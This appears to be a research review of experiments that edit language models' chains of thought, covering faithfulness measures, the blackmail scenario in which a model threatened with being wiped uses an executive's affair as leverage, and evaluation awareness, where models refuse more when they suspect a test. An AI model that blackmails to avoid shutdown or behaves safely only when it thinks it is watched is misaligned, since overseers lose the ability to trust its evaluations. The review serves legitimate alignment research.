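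Let $u$ be the share of runs in which the model reasons from the edited step, and $d$ the share in which the edit only throws it off, so that it picks one of $m$ wrong answers at random. Then

$$P(\text{any change})=u+d,\qquad P(\text{flip to target})=u+\frac{d}{m}$$

If $u$ is 40%, $d$ is 30% and there are ten wrong answers, the edit changes the answer in 70% of runs but changes it to the target in 43%. The second figure is much closer to $u$, the share of runs in which the model used the edited step.

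Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used problems with the same structure as the one about teachers, with two to six steps and made-up words that the models couldn't know from training. When they edited a step in the text, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. In about a quarter of these cases, the edited step was the last one, which names the answer, so the model could copy it. Even if all of those edits worked, the success rate on the earlier steps would be about 84%. On those steps, the model had to look up the next fact and continue from there, so these cases are better evidence for belief editing than the experiments with planted instructions.

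They also tried changing the step without changing the visible text. Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for each token. They took the activations from a run in which the model itself wrote the other name and substituted them at one layer of the original run. This technique is called activation patching. At layer 8 of 36, it produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% when they put the same activations at a random position. They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its own steps, and that researchers should treat the resulting scores as upper bounds.

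The gap of 11 points is not strong evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. Patching the relevant fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so patching itself apparently fails in some cases. Substituting activations at layer 8 also leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where it can still affect later tokens. Editing the text directly tests what a model does after reading an edited sentence.

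Flip-to-target is no stricter than counting any change when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the coding agent mentions the broken test. A researcher could avoid this by choosing an outcome with many possible values. She might insert "Priya looks after the rounding tests" and record whom the agent addresses in its final message, then repeat the experiment with a dozen other names. If the addressee changes with the name, the agent is using the content of the sentence, because a general increase in conscientiousness wouldn't produce that pattern.

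### Answers that bypass the text

The strongest claims that models disregard their reasoning come from Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*. They use the term causal bypass for cases in which a model's answer doesn't depend on the reasoning it has written. To measure this, they replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning. $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ is the resulting fall in the log-probability of a fixed answer, and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the fall when they did the same to an equal number of tokens elsewhere. They count any rise as zero. The influence of the reasoning is then

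$$\text{CMI}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}}-\Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}}+\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

and the bypass score is $1-\text{CMI}$. On two factual questions the influence was 0, which means complete bypass. On three arithmetic problems it ranged from 0 to 0.13, and on three logic problems from 0 to 0.56.

The experiment used eight prompts and a tiny model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. Its measure of influence can also miss reasoning that mattered. If replacing the reasoning and replacing the control tokens both cut the log-probability by 3, the influence comes out as 0. Something like this may have happened with one factual question and one logic problem, where replacing the control tokens had large effects.

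Averaging influence over all layers also gives a low score even when an answer depends entirely on the text, because patching a step only has an effect at some layers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that the effect disappeared after about the middle of the network, presumably because the relevant information had already passed to later tokens. Two of the arithmetic problems that averaged 0.13 or less reached the maximum influence of 1 at some layers.

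Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give a useful definition of bypass but not much evidence about how common it is. The low scores on factual questions do fit the 2023 results on easy science questions. A model that can recall the answer doesn't need to derive it, and may have chosen it before the reasoning begins.

### Does an edit change the mechanism it is meant to measure?

Kang and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model may rely on a step until somebody edits it. They had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, for example, the reasoning begins "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641. Across 256 such problems, it wrote the number that followed from the edit only 21.1% of the time. An experimenter might conclude that the model mostly ignores its running total.

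To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other additions that contained no edit, then forced the model to use those patterns while it processed the edited problems. It now followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With patterns from 20 edited additions, the rate was 14.7%, so forcing a pattern on the model doesn't by itself make it follow edits. The model probably does use its running total normally, but the edit causes it to draw on other parts of the text instead. If so, the 21.1% badly understates how much the number mattered in the unedited run.

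This didn't hold at the step where the model only had to copy its final sum. There, both sets of attention patterns made it follow the edit less often. An edit could also have the opposite problem and activate a process that the model wasn't using. In the warehouse case, "Nobody will check this against the log" could lead the model to consider its chances of being caught when it otherwise wouldn't have.

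Another of their results makes the objection less worrying. The running total appears twice in a row, and the model's response depended on whether the two copies agreed. Changing only the first 511 worked 9.4% of the time and changing only the second worked 21.1%, but changing both worked 100% of the time, even though the new total was still wrong for 111 + 400. Similarly, changing only the last copy of the sum never affected the final answer, while changing the last two did in 99.2% of cases. The model therefore draws on other information when the text is inconsistent, as it probably would after its own mistake, rather than resisting edits in general.

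If the warehouse model had written twice that Dana would check the report, the researcher should therefore change both sentences. A neutral control sentence won't reveal the problem, because it contradicts nothing and so doesn't prompt the model to draw on other parts of the text. She could add a control sentence that contradicts an irrelevant detail in the earlier text, such as the colour of the form. If that also changes how often the model makes up an entry, contradictions in general are affecting its behaviour.

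Controlling attention is a more direct check, but it would be hard to use on ordinary reasoning. Kang and colleagues could transfer attention patterns between problems because they had put all 256 chains of thought into the same template, with only the numbers differing. Free-form chains of thought don't line up this way. Letting the model write the new sentence itself might cause less disruption.

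Even good controls don't fully answer the objection, because both the belief arm and the control arm contain an edit. Comparing them shows how the model responds to one edited text versus another, but not what it was relying on in the original run. This matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether the line about Dana kept the model honest, and much less to one who wants to know what the model does when its chain of thought includes the claim that nobody will check.

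### When the text governs the action

Editing the reasoning tends to matter most when the model needs it to answer well. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning raised accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while accuracy on the easiest science questions was 96% with or without it. On seven of the eight collections, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the answer was less likely to change when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A stronger model may therefore respond less to an edit on the same task simply because it needs the text less.

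The model also has to be able to follow the reasoning. With activation patching, Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer 68% of the time on two-step problems but only 30% on six-step ones, whereas Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% throughout. In the 2023 experiments, models with fewer than 13 billion weights gained little or nothing from reasoning. Models probably rely on the text most for tasks that they can do only with written steps.

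The effect of an edit also depends on how settled the decision is. In another experiment on the grid, Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning at various points, added a sentence claiming that a second look at the grid showed the model's second-choice move to be correct, and again forced a move at once. When the model's move in the unedited run had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to the move that the added sentence endorsed. When that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. So an edit that works in the borderline cases that experimenters tend to choose will probably have less effect when the model is nearly certain.

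A belief edit is most likely to change what the model does when the reasoning can't continue without the edited fact, as in the problems about teachers. "Real customers depend on this code" is much less likely to have an effect, because the coding agent can finish its work and write its message without using that sentence. A small effect therefore wouldn't show that the agent had rejected the claim. The researcher could look for saved chains of thought in which the agent wrote that whether to skip the test depended on who used the code, and insert her sentence there, so that the agent would need the fact for its next step. But those are the runs in which the belief is most likely to matter, and its effect in a typical run would probably be smaller.

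## Should the inserted sentence come from the researcher or from the model?

The researcher wrote "Real customers depend on this code" herself, so she could make it state exactly the belief she wanted to test. But the coding agent might never have written that sentence at that point, and may ignore or contradict it a few lines later. She could instead sample many next sentences from the agent and keep one that states the belief. That sentence would fit the reasoning before it, but she could only choose among sentences the agent might have written anyway.

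An edit is on-policy if the model generated the new text at that point, and off-policy if the text came from a person, another model or another context. Because the model has no record of who wrote a sentence, any difference in their effects must come from what the sentences say and how well they fit where they appear.

### The blackmail and whistleblowing experiments

*Thought Branches* compares the two kinds of edit in scenarios where a model may expose private information. In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that Kyle, an executive, will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. The researchers tried to deter the model with single sentences:

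1. In each chain of thought, they picked the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance.
2. They chose six meanings that might discourage blackmail: another option, a consequence, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause, and a question about the current approach.
3. For the off-policy edits, they used handwritten sentences, sentences from other models' reasoning, and sentences that the same model had written in other runs.
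4. For the on-policy edits, they sampled a batch of sentences from the model at the chosen position. They turned these into vectors and kept the ones whose cosine similarity to the intended meaning was high enough.
5. They let the model continue and measured the change in how often it blackmailed or blew the whistle.

The effects of all three kinds of off-policy sentence clustered near zero. The sampled sentences had much larger effects, usually in one direction, and for some targets they cut the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%.

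Slides from March 2026 about *Thought Branches* attribute the difference to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites foreign text because it seems "not me" or "not relevant". A researcher could fix "not me" by copying the model's style, but she could fix "not relevant" only by writing about whatever the model was considering at that moment.

The paper's data only partly fit this explanation. The researchers also classified what happened in the 128 characters on either side of each edit. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the inserted sentence weren't there after 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of sampled ones. But it changed its plan about equally often, after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of sampled ones. So the model usually responded to the handwritten text, yet the final outcome hardly changed.

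One of the paper's examples suggests why. The model had written that only Kyle could start the wipe, and the handwritten sentence was "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considered telling others about Kyle's affair so that somebody would remove him in time, a new plan that still relied on the affair. A vague question can push some runs away from blackmail and others towards it, and its average effect would then be close to zero.

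There are also reasons to think that the comparison was somewhat unequal:

- The researchers picked positions by a measure that itself relies on resampling, which could favour sampled sentences. They repeated the test at random positions and saw a similar pattern, so this probably isn't the main explanation.
- A sampled sentence expressing doubt is available only where the model was already fairly likely to express doubt. Those may be the places where its plan was easiest to change.
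- The paper describes the off-policy sentences as insertions and the sampled ones as candidate replacements. If the original sentence stayed in place in one arm but not in the other, the arms differed in more than the source of the new text.

The researchers also had an agent write sentences, using the model's log-probabilities to choose wording the model was likely to produce. These sentences still had less effect than the sampled ones, possibly because a sentence can be likely simply by being bland, which leaves the model little to act on.

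The advantage of sampled text may not extend to other tasks. On maths problems, the model carried on unaffected after 32.3% of sampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, the opposite of the pattern in the blackmail scenario. *Thought Branches* suggests that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. A factual claim such as "Real customers depend on this code" might be more like a mathematical correction than like the question "But is that ethical?", though nobody seems to have tested this.

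### Ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* also uses a resilience score to measure how persistently a model returns to an idea after its removal. The researchers cut the chain of thought at a sentence, resample the rest, and look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the old one. If it is close enough, they cut there and resample again. The score is the number of rounds that the idea survives. The stricter version of counterfactual importance, which uses only continuations in which the idea never returns, is

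$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\,\big\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

$T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of the new continuation, and the other symbols mean the same as in the definition of counterfactual importance. With the ordinary measure, every category of sentence in the blackmail scenario looked about equally important. With the stricter one, sentences that make a plan stood out, such as one proposing an email to Kyle that threatens to expose the affair.

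Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no importance, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. They also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Inserting them barely changed the rate of blackmail, even when the model had written them itself, so an on-policy sentence can still have little effect on the model's behavior.

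The paper interprets these statements as rationalisations that don't drive the blackmail, while noting that this isn't definitive. I would conclude only that writing the statement makes little difference to the blackmail. The emails announcing the wipe remain in the prompt whether or not the statement is there, so a model that cared about surviving could still act on them.

The more resilient a belief is, the more work the researcher has to do to edit it. If the warehouse model keeps restating that Dana will check the report, replacing one sentence will test very little.

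### Inserting the same text repeatedly

Another group of researchers compared on-policy and off-policy edits in 2026 and found roughly the reverse. Their aim was to steer models towards whatever behaviour they had chosen for each setting, and they tried three methods:

- **Targeted substitution:** when a listed phrase appeared in the reasoning, they cut there and put in a prewritten sentence.
- **Random insertion:** they added the same prewritten text at random positions, on average about once every 150 words, or every tenth of the chain of thought.
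- **On-policy resampling:** when a listed phrase appeared, they regenerated the text from just before it until the phrase was gone, with up to ten attempts.

The researchers capped the number of interventions per run and varied the cap. In their blackmail setting, which used DeepSeek-R1, the listed words included "leverage" and "pressure". Their evaluation-awareness setting used a Nemotron model that had been separately trained to add type hints to its code when it detected signs of an evaluation. The listed phrases in that setting were ones that mark a change in the model's reasoning, such as "Wait, but".

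Random insertion generally worked best, and on-policy resampling did little in any setting, however many interventions the researchers allowed. Editing also helped when they had already added steering text to the prompt and tuned its wording. In the blackmail setting, inserting every 3% of the chain of thought had about the same effect as inserting every 12%. The number of insertions may still matter, because the cap limited it at either spacing.

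### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict over on-policy edits may come from using one name for two operations. *Thought Branches* samples sentences and keeps those with a wanted meaning, while the steering researchers only discarded text that contained an unwanted phrase. Discarding a phrase still lets the model express the same idea in other words, for example by writing that Kyle would hate for his wife to find out instead of using the word "leverage".

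Here is an example with invented numbers. At some point in the reasoning, 5% of the sentences that the model might write question the blackmail plan, 35% advance it using the word "leverage", and 60% advance it in other words. The model goes on to blackmail in 20% of runs after a questioning sentence and in 90% of runs after any other. Without an edit, the rate is

$$0.05\times0.20+0.95\times0.90=86.5\%$$

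Rejecting "leverage" leaves the 5% and the 60%, so questioning sentences now make up 5 out of every 65. The rate becomes

$$\tfrac{5}{65}\times0.20+\tfrac{60}{65}\times0.90\approx84.6\%$$

Keeping only the questioning sentences lowers it to 20%. All the sentences are on-policy and the model is the same throughout, so the choice of rule alone could produce either a large effect or a negligible one. In the steering experiments, most rejections needed only one or two attempts, which suggests that the model easily found another way to continue. The steering researchers similarly suggest that resampling gave them new phrasings of the same behaviour.

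Prewritten text did almost nothing in *Thought Branches* but worked well in the steering experiments. Repetition could explain the difference. Suppose one insertion turns the model away from blackmail in 5% of runs. If ten insertions acted independently and the model never turned back, they would turn it away in $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of runs. Real insertions wouldn't be independent, and I'm unsure whether that would raise or lower the figure. The model might disregard a sentence that it has already dismissed three times. But Kang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b followed a wrong number far more often when both copies of it agreed, so repeated text may be harder to dismiss.

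Repetition can't be the full explanation, because one substitution was sometimes enough. In an example from the evaluation-awareness setting, the researchers replaced "Wait, but" with "So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation." The model treated this as true and wrote its code without type hints. The replacement directly asserts the fact that training had linked to this behaviour, whereas the sentences in *Thought Branches* were mostly questions and hedges, such as "But I'm not sure." A single off-policy sentence may well work when it asserts something that settles the choice.

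The grid-world experiment by Okcu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added a sentence flatly asserting that another move was correct, which usually changed the model's choice. When the sentence instead supported the move the model already favoured, that move's average probability rose from 0.757 to 0.989. However, they forced the model to choose immediately, so their results don't show that the effect would last through another thousand words of reasoning.

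Longer foreign passages often do affect the model's answer. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted models that were solving problems correctly and inserted the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question. They used problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. After the interruption, the average success rate was 74.9% across 15 models in maths and 59.1% in coding. In maths, the small Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time and the much larger AM-Thinking-32B only 33.4%. Better scores on ordinary benchmarks didn't predict better recovery, so a researcher can't assume that a more capable model will be more likely to disregard her edit.

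But a model that is thrown off by a passage isn't necessarily using what it says. Li and Goyal also gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning about maths problems that the weaker models could rarely or never solve. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems shared by all the models tested. They may have been unable to finish the argument even if they accepted every step. Still, the two tests together are a reason not to simply make the inserted text longer, since a long passage could change the outcome by disrupting the model's reasoning without making it act on the belief.

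### An experiment that would decide it

A researcher could settle most of this by running all the methods on the same prefixes. She would take blackmail traces from one model, choose the positions in advance, and sample a large batch of sentences at each. She would keep only the positions where at least one sampled sentence had the intended meaning, and write her own sentence for each. A judge that didn't know the source would check that the handwritten and sampled sentences made equally strong claims. In every arm, she would replace the original sentence with the new one, so that all arms lost the same text. In the repeated arms, she would edit at ten positions.

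| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| One sampled sentence chosen for its meaning, against one resampled only to avoid a phrase | Whether the selection rule explains the on-policy results |
| One handwritten sentence, against one sampled sentence with the same meaning | Whether foreign text is weaker in itself |
| One handwritten sentence, against the same sentence ten times | Whether repetition makes up for this |
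| Ten handwritten sentences, against ten neutral ones | Whether the content matters, or only the interruptions |
| A handwritten assertion, against a handwritten question | Whether the sentences in *Thought Branches* were too mild |

I expect the selection rule to explain most of the on-policy conflict, because the two rules select very different sentences. I'm much less confident that repetition explains the rest. If ten handwritten questions worked no better than one, but a single handwritten assertion worked well, the difference would come from the content of the sentences.

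The neutral arm matters more for testing beliefs than for steering, because someone who only wants a model to stop blackmailing people needn't care why the insertions work. Suppose the warehouse researcher inserts "Nobody will check this" ten times. A model that believed this would be unlikely to keep mentioning it. The repetition may make the model think about oversight far more than the belief would, or the model may take the sentence as an instruction. She should insert the sentence again only where the model has returned to the idea that Dana will check, and insert a control sentence at matching points in the neutral arm.

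### Beliefs that the model would almost never voice

On-policy editing works best when the model already states the belief in some of its runs. If a fraction $\pi$ of sampled sentences state it, the researcher needs $1/\pi$ samples on average to find one. In the warehouse case, the model has read Dana's promise to go through the report, so it might write in only one of 10,000 samples that nobody will check. Sentences are short, so drawing 10,000 of them at one position might be feasible, but the method is impractical if the rate is one in a billion.

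The researcher would run into the filter's errors before running out of budget. Suppose one sample in 10,000 states the belief, and the filter recognises every such sentence but also wrongly passes 1% of the others. It then passes one correct sentence and about 100 wrong ones, so roughly 99% of what the researcher keeps doesn't state the belief. Cosine similarity is an especially poor filter here because it can confuse a sentence with its opposite, and the sentence the model is most likely to write, "Dana will check this against the log," is the opposite of the one the researcher wants.

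Even a correct match would lose much of the advantage of being on-policy. The sentence is in the model's own style, which helps with "not me". But the model had only a one in 10,000 chance of writing it, and it goes against the evidence of an email that the model can still read. The model therefore has about as much reason to correct the statement as if the researcher had typed it.

She could approach the belief in stages. Suppose that "Dana has dozens of reports to get through on Friday" comes up in one sample out of ten. Once it is in place, "She'll probably only skim the totals" comes up equally often, followed at the same rate by "She won't open the log" and then "So nobody will check this entry". Selecting one sentence at a time takes about 40 samples, instead of about 10,000 to get all four at once, and each sentence fits the one before it. The drawback is that she has edited four sentences,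 and the first three give the model reasons for the fourth. If the model makes up the entry, the cause could be the conclusion or the description of an overworked colleague, so she would need a control passage that contains the first three sentences and ends differently.

The reason the model never voices the belief also matters. The coding agent may not mention customers because nothing prompted it to. A handwritten sentence about them then contradicts nothing, and the agent may accept it readily. The warehouse model, however, has good evidence that somebody will check, so it doesn't write "Nobody will check this." That evidence remains whoever writes the sentence, so the researcher would do better to change Dana's email.

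## What happens when a model is made to reason that it is being tested?

Models often write, unprompted, that someone may be testing them. A typical sentence is "The user might be testing my boundaries", and researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness. Unlike most beliefs, this one is often already stated in the model's own words, so a researcher who wants to edit it can find it there.

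Researchers also have a practical reason to study how suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. Before releasing a model, a company sends it hundreds of harmful requests and counts the refusals. If the model refuses partly because it suspects a test, it will refuse less often when ordinary users make the same requests, and the score will overstate how safe it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The paper also cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who tested training meant to stop models from scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own). A model that suspected a test could distort such results too.

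Some evidence suggests that believing it is being tested changes how a model behaves. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses an experiment in which Anthropic weakened some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned evaluations much less often and misbehaved more. This technique, activation steering, adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs. The vector may also directly affect the model's tendency to refuse, so changing one sentence in the reasoning tests the belief more specifically.

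If a model mentions being tested in a share $v$ of runs, and each mention raises the chance of refusal by $\delta$ percentage points, the measured refusal rate is $v\delta$ points too high. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) estimated both numbers in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. Models mentioned a test in roughly 3 to 6% of runs, and refused 3 to 18 points more often in those runs. Even the highest values of both would inflate the refusal rate by only about one point.

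The distortion can be much larger on some prompts. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) chose prompts that made Qwen3-32B suspect it was being tested. On 52 of these, the model mentioned a test in 37% of runs. It refused in 63% of those runs and 36% of the others. Its overall refusal rate was therefore 46%, ten points higher than in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

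Both calculations assume that the mention causes the extra refusals. But an alarming request could make a model both suspect a test and refuse, even if the suspicion had no effect on the refusal. Editing the reasoning can distinguish these possibilities.

### One sentence at the start of the reasoning

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, found the largest effects. They took 313 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT collection and wrapped each in a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. The jailbreak asked the model to play an amoral character who never refuses. They then started the model's reasoning with "The user seems to be evaluating my safety and testing my boundaries here ..." and had the model finish the second sentence.

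Making models reason that they were being tested raised the share of safe responses by an average of 33 percentage points across 17 models, according to the March 2026 revision of the paper. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the share rose from 9% to 98% according to the abstract, or to 96% according to the full results. Averaged separately, the rise was about 51 points for the eight reasoning models and 17 points for the other nine. DeepSeek-R1's share rose only from 1% to 8%. On these requests, that model often acts against its own reasoning, giving an unsafe answer in 94.4% of the cases in which its reasoning leaned towards refusing.

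Fan and colleagues also tried describing the evaluation in the system prompt, including its theme, its scoring and its possible consequences. Here are the shares of safe responses for five of the models:

| Model | No mention of a test | Test described in system prompt | Sentence in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 40% | 96% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41% | 63% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% | 80% |
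| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% | 8% |

QwQ-32B mentioned the evaluation in only 43% of the runs with the system prompt. If it answered safely in 96% of those runs and 9% of the rest, it would have answered safely in about 46% overall, close to the measured 40%. So the system prompt may have worked less well mainly because the model often didn't mention the evaluation in its reasoning.

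That can't explain Mistral Large, where the system prompt had much more effect than the edit. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3 may depend less on their written thinking, since they aren't reasoning models and wrote it out because they were prompted to. But DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and shows the same pattern. The system prompt also gave the models more information than the edit did, since it described how the evaluators would score them.

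In another setting, the prompt falsely suggested that nobody was evaluating the model, so the inserted sentence contradicted the prompt. The sentence still raised the share of safe responses by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 30 in a matching setting without the false suggestion. Most models apparently followed the inserted reasoning rather than the prompt. Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, as its gain fell from 64 points to 4.

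The main weakness of the experiment is that Fan and colleagues report no control sentence, so the 33 points include any effect of starting the reasoning with somebody else's words. More seriously, they also include any effect of the unfinished "So I should". After a sentence about testing boundaries, it reads like the lead-in to a refusal, and a model could complete it that way without any view about whether it is being evaluated. A control might have been "The user seems to be writing in English and asking for several paragraphs here. So I should". The experiment shows that the whole prefix makes most models safer, but not how much of this comes from the belief that they are being tested.

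### Eight models that barely changed

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. They tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B, on four benchmarks of 500 items each. The safety benchmark scored how harmful the model's responses were. The alignment benchmark put the model in scenarios where misaligned behaviour would be useful to it. The third benchmark contained moral dilemmas, and the fourth contained political statements on which a model could lean left, lean right or stay noncommittal.

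They compared reasoning with and without a mention of evaluation in three ways:

- They ran each model ten times per prompt and compared the runs that mentioned a test with those that didn't, without editing anything.
- They inserted a sentence about being evaluated into reasoning that had none, either at the very start or about a third of the way through. Their control sentences were remarks about the model's own thinking that had nothing to do with evaluation.
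- They cut the reasoning just before its first mention of a test and resampled until the model finished without one, allowing up to 20 attempts. In the control arm, they resampled from just after the mention.

They measured the size of each change with Cohen's $\omega$. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in category $i$ when the reasoning mentions a test, and $q_i$ is the share when it doesn't, the usual definition is

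$$\omega=\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{q_i}}$$

By convention, an $\omega$ of 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one. With all the models pooled, inserting the sentence a third of the way through never produced an $\omega$ above 0.06. Removing mentions produced at most 0.12. In the unedited runs, differences reached 3.7 percentage points and an $\omega$ of 0.31, mainly on the safety benchmark. Results on the alignment benchmark stayed flat for every model in every comparison.

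Inserting the sentence at the start had more effect. On the political statements, it moved 11.3% of answers to the noncommittal category, an $\omega$ of 0.27. The same kind of edit a third of the way through gave an $\omega$ of 0.01.

Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so the mention reflects the answer instead of causing it. The effect of position supports the first part of this explanation. By the time a model has written a third of its reasoning about a political statement, it may already have said which side has the better argument, and inserting a sentence there does not remove that text.

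But this doesn't show that natural suspicions come too late to matter. A model might suspect a test from its first sentence, in which case inserting the sentence at the start would better imitate what happens naturally. To find out, a researcher could record where each model first mentions a test in its unedited runs and insert the sentence at those positions. She should also use more varied sentences, because Knecht and colleagues used only a few, which they wrote to fit any benchmark. *Thought Branches* found that sentences a model didn't write at that point can have much less effect than ones it did.

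### Removing a suspicion that comes back

Aranguri and Bloom also ran a causal test using Kimi K2.5 and FORTRESS, a collection of harmful requests written to get past a model's defences. They sampled continuations from just before and just after the sentence in which the model mentioned a test. According to Zhuang and Aranguri, the sentence itself caused the change in how often the model complied.

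Zhuang and Aranguri tried the same thing with Qwen3-32B on 44 FORTRESS prompts. When the model continued from before the removed sentence, it still mentioned a test in 66% of the continuations, and in more than half of those it did so in the first new sentence. They therefore drew no causal conclusion from the removals.

Their published counts do allow a rough estimate, though. The idea often returns, but it is still fair to compare all the continuations from before the sentence with all those from after it, because nothing the model writes affects which group a continuation belongs to. Take the runs in which the model had suspected a test of its safety. Pooling the counts gives a refusal rate of 74.6% after the sentence and 73.5% before it. This gap of 1.1 points understates the effect of the idea, since the idea was absent from only 31% of the continuations in the "before" group. Correcting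 for that gives

$$\text{effect}\approx\frac{R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}}}{P(\text{idea absent}\mid\text{before})}=\frac{1.1}{0.31}\approx3.5\text{ points}$$

The calculation assumes that a suspicion has the same effect whether the model writes it at the original position or a few sentences later. It also applies only to runs where the model would drop the idea after the cut, and those may be the runs where the suspicion was weakest. Removing the sentence made no visible difference when the model had suspected a test of its abilities, with refusal rates of 45.5% and 45.7%.

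Comparing only the continuations sampled from just before the sentence gives a much larger figure. The model refused in 76.3% of those that returned to the idea of a safety test and in 67.2% of those that didn't, a gap of 9 points. But this comparison has the same selection problem as the stricter measure in *Thought Branches*, because the model may not think of a test when it has already started planning the harmful answer. Knecht and colleagues have a similar problem with their removals, because they resampled until they found a continuation without the idea.

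*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) separately estimates how much QwQ-32B's own mentions of a test affect its refusals. The researchers chose 5,000 neurons whose activity differs when a model is writing about a test, and held each at its average value for other text. Across several models and benchmarks, the share of runs that mentioned a test fell from 13–52% to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused less often, but the loss of these mentions accounted for only 4 to 10% of that drop. The model refused less even in runs that would not have mentioned a test.

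This is the same model whose safe responses rose from 9% to 96% when Fan and colleagues wrote the suspicion at the start. The two results are compatible, because Fan and colleagues measured how the model responds when every run opens with a strongly worded suspicion, including runs where it wouldn't have had one on its own. Feng and colleagues estimated how much the model's own sentences contribute to its refusals, and those sentences may mostly appear in runs where it would have refused anyway. The rest of the fall in refusals could come from neurons that affect refusal directly, or from suspicions that the model doesn't write down, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests are fairly common in Claude.

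The contribution of the model's own sentences about being tested matters more than the effect of an inserted one to someone worried about misleading safety scores. The effect of an inserted sentence becomes relevant if future models start to mention tests in most of their runs.

### Which test does the model suspect?

A model can suspect that it is being tested on what it can do or on what it is willing to do. In the unedited runs that Zhuang and Aranguri collected from Qwen3-32B, the model refused in 35% of runs that didn't mention a test, 43% of those that mentioned a test of its abilities, and 80% of those that mentioned a test of its safety.

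To find out whether the text itself contributed, they took one run without any mention of a test for each of 52 prompts. They cut the reasoning at a random sentence, added a new one, and sampled 50 continuations. They did this with twelve sentences, all of which began "Wait, the user might be testing". One ended simply with "me". Of the other eleven, five suggested a test of ability and six a test of safety. These are the refusal rates for eight of them:

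| Ending of the inserted sentence | Kind of test | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | Ability | 48.8% |
| "me for capabilities" | Ability | 55.9% |
| "me" | Unspecified | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | Safety | 60.4% |
| "if I can generate such content" | Ability | 61.6% |
| "me for safety" | Safety | 61.7% |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | Safety | 68.5% |
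| "my ability to refuse" | Safety | 70.7% |

Zhuang and Aranguri predicted that the ability sentences would lower refusals, relative to the unspecified one, and that the safety sentences would raise them. Ten of the eleven did. If each had been equally likely to go either way, at least ten would have matched the prediction only about 0.6% of the time. The exception was "if I can generate such content", perhaps because it reminds the model of what the content is. For three of the safety endings, including "my boundaries", the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same general pattern and the same exception. (Parts of the paper's text describe these refusal rates as compliance rates, which reverses the direction. The full results and the worked example both show that the safety sentences raised refusals.)

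The shared opening is useful because any effect of interrupting the model or writing "Wait" should be about the same for all twelve endings.

The gap of 21.9 points between the highest and lowest rates is less informative than it looks, because "my ability to refuse" comes close to telling the model to refuse, and "my ability to follow complex instructions" comes close to telling it to do what the user asks. The gap also depends heavily on some of the prompts, and falls to 4.6 points without the 21 that contributed most. A cleaner comparison is between "me for capabilities" and "me for safety", which differ by one word, and neither hints at an action. Their rates differ by 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 9.5. The kind of test therefore appears to matter, though much less than the unedited runs suggest.

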